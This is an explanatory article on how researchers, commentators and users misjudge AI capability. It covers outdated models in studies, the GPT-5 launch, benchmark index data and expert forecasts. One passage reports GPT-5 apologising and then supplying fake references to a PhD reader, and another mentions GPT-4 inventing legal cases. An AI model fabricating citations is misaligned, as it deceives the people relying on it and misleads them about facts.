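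The study appeared in February 2026. GPT-4o had come out 21 months earlier, and ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2, as Axios reports. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that the study covered only three models.

The study's findings may still apply to newer models. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models did much better than the people who used them. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. A newer model might help people more by asking better questions, or people might still leave out the symptom that matters, and only repeating the study with a newer model can show which is true.

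Gringras and Salahshoor looked for signs that sceptics test old models to make AI look bad, and found none. The models tested in papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the best model than those tested in papers with positive ones.

### When an older or cheaper model is the right choice

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a study can test a model far behind the best one and still be correct. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many results would change with a better model. For example, a paper may correctly find that GPT-4 invents legal cases, but the best model of 2026 may or may not do the same.

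Researchers also have good reasons to test weaker models. A leading model with reasoning turned up can cost 10 to 100 times as much per word as a smaller one from the same company, and many grants don't cover that. A school may want to know how well a model within its budget marks essays, and a hospital may need one that runs on its own computers so that patient data stays in the hospital. A study of the most expensive model would be less useful to them. Researchers who track how AI changes over time have to keep testing old models alongside new ones.

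Giving up slow research would not help either. Julia Powles, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in Axios that the only existing checks on AI development are inside the companies. Peer-reviewed studies are one way for outsiders to add checks of their own, even if the studies arrive late.

### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It asks authors to report:

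- the exact version of the model, how they reached it and when they tested it
- why they chose that version, whether they claim to measure the best available AI or a model in common use, and what they compared it with
- whether reasoning was on, how much the model could reason, and what tools, harness and prompts it had
- how they sampled the answers, how often they repeated the test, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence

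They want journals to reject a paper without review unless it states the exact model version, the kind of claim it makes, and the reasoning mode. Authors could do this in about two sentences, such as "We tested gpt-5.4-mini because clinics can afford it, and we make no claim about the best available AI. We switched its reasoning mode off."

The separate specification for the checklist has a different rule, which would reject papers that omit the exact version or the test date. The researchers have not yet reconciled this rule with the first. There is a strong case for requiring the date, since missing dates are the main reason nobody knows how large the gap in the audit is.

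A checklist alone may change little. CONSORT-AI, an existing guideline for clinical trials of AI, already requires trials to report the version of the algorithm. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify what they had tested. They think journals could solve this by enforcing the existing rules at submission. Gringras and Salahshoor also want research funders to pay for access to better models.

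Bin Tareaf and colleagues also suggest that trials commit to the newest model at registration, or treat the model as a part that researchers can replace during the trial. Replacing it would keep a long trial up to date, but the overall result would describe a mixture of models. Readers could learn what each model contributed only if the trial reported its results separately.

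## The launch of GPT-5: how public opinion and measurement parted

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Opinion on it formed within days, whereas a medical trial may be published almost two years after the release of the model it tested. Many users were disappointed, and by the following week prominent commentators were writing that AI progress had stalled. On the main measures of capability, however, GPT-5 was about as good as expected from the trend.

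### Promises and faults

People expected a lot from GPT-5, partly because of its name. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been an obvious leap, and GPT-5 had taken longer than OpenAI planned. Sam Altman promised that it would give even free ChatGPT users the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* lists similar claims by OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that AI was starting to get better than humans at almost all intellectual tasks, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had said that superintelligence was "now in sight".

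Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. One cause was a fault in the router, the software that decides which of GPT-5's models gets a question. Some of these models answer at once, while others reason first. The part of the router that switched between them was broken for much of the first day. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

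OpenAI had also removed older models that many people liked, and more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get GPT-4o back. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, some performance charts in the launch video were wrong, which Altman attributed to tired staff. Within days OpenAI brought back GPT-4o and promised paying users higher limits.

Even when the router worked, the name "GPT-5" covered versions with very different capabilities. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, noted that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index at high reasoning effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4.1 is 12.5 points below GPT-5. If the two indexes roughly agree, the best and worst versions of GPT-5 were almost a year of progress apart. Users often couldn't tell which version had answered them.

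### The claim that progress had stalled

Five days after the launch, Newport's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (The New Yorker, 2025) presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. Newport argues that earlier leaps came from pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. When making models bigger brought smaller gains, companies turned to post-training, which improves an existing model at particular kinds of tasks. Newport compares post-training to tuning a car instead of building a faster one, and expects it to produce better products but no more large leaps.

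Gary Marcus wrote that nobody with intellectual integrity could still believe that "pure scaling will get us to AGI". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, replied that the company's scaling laws still held. GPT-5 was a poor test of that dispute because, according to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, it wasn't a significantly bigger model. Its modest improvement shows little about what a much bigger model could do.

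Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. He meant predictions that one model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other. In the full post, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he calls AGI overhyped but also describes "strong improvement". His colleague Sriram Krishnan was blunter, saying that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025).

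Transformer feared that the launch would give officials a false sense of security. The launch may have done so, but the two men's posts don't show that GPT-5 changed their minds, since they could already have held these views.

### What the measurements showed

OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and most of the improvement had arrived with them. These are approximate scores from Epoch AI's index:

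| Model | Released | ECI | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 11 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 |

GPT-5 was only 2 points better than o3-pro but 24 points better than GPT-4. On a benchmark where o3-pro scores 50%, GPT-5 should score between 54% and 60%, depending on the benchmark's slope. Few people would notice that difference in conversation. On a benchmark where GPT-4 scores 20%, GPT-5 should score between 63% and 97%.

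Altman told Congress in 2023 that gradual releases give people and institutions time to adjust. They also make each step easy to dismiss, much as an instructor who drives with Ana every week may hardly notice her progress, while an aunt who last rode with her two years ago is astonished. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that there was only one intermediate release, GPT-3.5, between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and little competition. After GPT-4, rivals kept releasing strong models as well. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. From February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

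Time horizons tell much the same story. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, which in turn was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. Since a little less time had passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, both increases amount to a doubling about every six months. (METR's later values of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5 would make the second increase about 45-fold.)

Epoch AI also found dramatic gains on ordinary benchmarks in both periods, but this is weaker evidence. It had to use different benchmarks for each period, because models had saturated most of the tests that GPT-3 could score on at all. It also looked for well-known benchmarks that the earlier model had struggled with, which leave the most room for improvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison is subjective.

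The disappointment had some basis, because GPT-5 did not leap ahead of its rivals. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model matched Google's and xAI's models on graduate-level science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On FrontierMath, it improved only in line with the trend. Transformer thinks OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger model, and that calling o3 "GPT-5" would have avoided the bad headlines. The capabilities would have been the same, but the public would have seen a 21-point jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

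### The year after

Progress continued after GPT-5's launch. In April 2026, eight and a half months later, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the index, 11 points above GPT-5, a rate of about 16 points a year. By September, the longest time horizon METR had measured on public models had risen from about 3 hours to about 40 hours.

However, the later data support part of Newport's argument. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. Developers teach models to reason mainly in post-training, so Newport was right about where the gains were coming from, though he was wrong to expect them to be small, at least on benchmarks.

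Marcus had told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 models, and an index of test scores can't show whether they were.

Sacks' observation that the leading models were close together also held up. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, almost the same as GPT-5.5 Pro. But rivals can stay level while all of them improve quickly, so this was never evidence about the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz considered Krishnan's claim reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, and wrong if it meant within several years. A single release could not have disproved the longer forecast.

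### What free and paying users had tried

Three days after the launch, Altman published figures on how many people used reasoning models on a given day, which Willison reproduces:

| ChatGPT users | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

OpenAI had released its first reasoning models almost a year before GPT-5, but until the launch fewer than 1% of free users used one on a typical day. Even after the launch, only a quarter of Plus subscribers did. These figures count single days, so more people must have tried one at some point.

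Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) uses these figures to explain why GPT-5's reception fell so far short of OpenAI's expectations. They do explain why many people underestimated AI before the launch. But they make the disappointment harder to understand, because people who had never used a reasoning model should have noticed the biggest improvement. The last version of GPT-4o scored 129 on the ECI, so a free user could have moved to a model 21 points higher overnight, while someone who already used o3 gained 3 points. Wildeford's subtitle calls GPT-5 a small step for intelligence and "a giant leap for normal people".

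For free users, the leap depended on the router sending their questions to the reasoning model. When it didn't, the people who lost out were those for whom GPT-5 could have made the most difference. Axios notes that GPT-5 was much less of an improvement without reasoning. The users who missed GPT-4o may also have cared more about its manner than its ability, and benchmark scores are irrelevant to that complaint.

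### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, argued that people were talking past each other because they had used different products. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT, perhaps a year earlier, and laughed at its mistakes. The other paid for the best coding agents, used them for technical work, and had watched them solve problems that would take a programmer days or weeks. Both groups accurately described what they had seen.

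His example was ChatGPT's voice mode, which could fumble very simple questions while OpenAI's coding agent Codex spent an hour reorganising an entire program. Willison (2026) adds that voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era. People might expect the AI they can talk to to be the smartest one, he writes, but it was one of the weaker ones. (His evidence is partly the model's own statement that its knowledge ended in April 2024, and models can be wrong about this.)

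Karpathy's explanation doesn't cover everyone. Thane Ruthenis, who commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's article in September 2025, had spent months using o3 for mathematics and Claude Opus 4.1 for programming, and came to think less of both. One reader of Newport's essay, who has a PhD in a very narrow field, switched to GPT-5's reasoning mode after another reader promised a huge improvement, but the model answered a question from work with what the reader called "a lot of confident BS". These are two anecdotes about models that are now old, but they show that access to a better model doesn't always improve someone's opinion of it.

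Karpathy's second group isn't neutral either. Its members work in the fields where AI is strongest, and METR's developer trial showed that experienced programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports that Karpathy spends 16 hours a day giving instructions to AI agents. It also describes a third group, who understand what AI can do and want no part of it. Someone who opposes AI may therefore still judge its abilities accurately.

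### Olympiad medals and misread clocks

Two people can use the same model on the same day and reach opposite conclusions about how capable it is, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports that AI can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, but that the best model reads an analogue clock correctly only about half the time. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier".

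Nearly every person who can solve olympiad problems learned to read a clock as a small child, so a medal is excellent evidence that its winner can tell the time. A model learns the two skills separately, from different data, so how well it does one isn't a good guide to how well it does the other.

Karpathy gives two reasons why AI improved so much faster at programming and mathematics than at other skills. One is that a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. The other is that programming is worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more of their staff to it. As a result, people who use ChatGPT for recipes and letters will see the least improvement.

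GPT-5's 24-point gain over GPT-4 is therefore compatible with a large change in programming and a small one in writing.

### How people come to overestimate AI

The same unevenness can make AI look better than it is, because people mostly share its striking results. Suppose a million people each give a model one task, and it does something brilliant one time in a thousand. That produces a thousand brilliant examples, and a reader who sees twenty of them may think they are typical. Blunders spread in the same way.

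GPT-5 was best at turning an idea into a working website or app, which makes a good demonstration. But a demonstration rarely shows whether the program is easy to maintain, and AI agents in early 2025 often left out the tests and documentation that real projects need. Some people who found GPT-5 less useful than its scores suggested may have been right about their own work.

Strong claims also help AI companies attract customers, staff and investors. The clearest documented case is Amodei's forecast in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By September, Zvi Mowshowitz's rough estimate was 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. The forecast was far too high for code in general, though a reader replied that Amodei might have meant only the code written at Anthropic.

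A speaker with a financial interest can still be sincere. Zvi Mowshowitz couldn't see what Anthropic had to gain from a forecast that would fail so soon and so publicly, and concluded that Amodei probably believed it. People inside a company see its newest models every day and may forget how long everyone else takes to adopt them.

Exaggerating AI's capabilities can also lead people to underestimate them later. Axios argues that the more AI companies promised, the more disappointing ordinary improvements became. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* likewise calls reports of a "wall" an example of expectations shaping reality. If Altman had promised a model slightly better than o3, nobody could have called GPT-5 a failure based on its scores.

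Fluent writing misleads people in a different way. When a person explains something clearly, uses the right technical terms, and cites the literature, the explanation usually rests on years of study. A language model can write that way about subjects it gets wrong. When Newport's reader with the PhD challenged GPT-5's answer, the model apologised and supplied references. The reader knew they were fake because the reader was their supposed author.

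The same reader edits an academic journal that receives more and more articles written by AI. The editor quickly recognises those in their own field as rubbish, but those in other fields often seem good at first glance. People are therefore most likely to overestimate AI on subjects they know little about, which is also where they are most likely to ask for its help.

### Whether experts forecast better

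Experts know more than the public about reasoning models and the jagged frontier, but the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. The institute collects predictions from AI experts and from people with a strong record in forecasting. The median expert forecast that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026, but the best model reached 33%.

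The index lets us convert this error into time. On a test with the slope of ARC-AGI, going from 14% to 33% takes about 5 ECI points, or four to five months at the current pace. On a flatter test like WeirdML, it takes about 14 points, or a year. The experts were wrong by more than a factor of two, but the field moves so fast that this amounts to about a year of progress at most.

Experts have also overestimated AI. The economists and machine-learning experts who made predictions for METR's developer trial expected AI to save developers a lot of time, but the measured time on tasks went up. Amodei knows as much about language models as almost anyone, and his forecast about code was too high by more than a factor of two.

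In these three cases, experts underestimated test scores and overestimated how much AI would change people's work. A likely reason is that a higher score requires only a better model, while a change in how people work also requires them to learn the tool, trust it and check its results. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and different people made each forecast. Still, raising every expert forecast because experts underestimated a benchmark would have made the other two forecasts less accurate.

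### What surveys can show

The AI Index 2026 reports that 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. The question was about whether the effect would be good, so the gap doesn't show that the public underestimates what AI can do. For example, a translator who believes that AI can do her whole job has good reason to answer "negative" because she thinks it is so capable.

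The experts' answers aren't a neutral standard either. People who expect AI to do good are more likely to work in the field, and many experts earn their living from it. Experts also use better models than most of the public. When a pollster asks about "AI", one person may think of voice mode and another of a coding agent that runs overnight, but the results combine their answers as if both had judged the same thing.

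Surveys are better at showing change. If pollsters had asked a random sample the same question in July and September 2025, the change in answers would have shown how much the launch of GPT-5 moved opinion. Most accounts of the public reaction rely instead on social media posts, articles and the petition for GPT-4o. Satisfied users rarely write posts or sign petitions, so the typical user may have been much less disappointed than the headlines suggested.

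A survey can show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI only if it asks questions that a test can check. Researchers could show people twenty tasks, such as reading a clock, correcting a tax form or repairing a program, and ask how often the best public model would succeed at each. They could then run the model a hundred times on every task and compare its success rates with people's guesses. Some people would probably overestimate how well the model reads a clock and underestimate how well it repairs a program, and an average over all twenty tasks would hide both mistakes.
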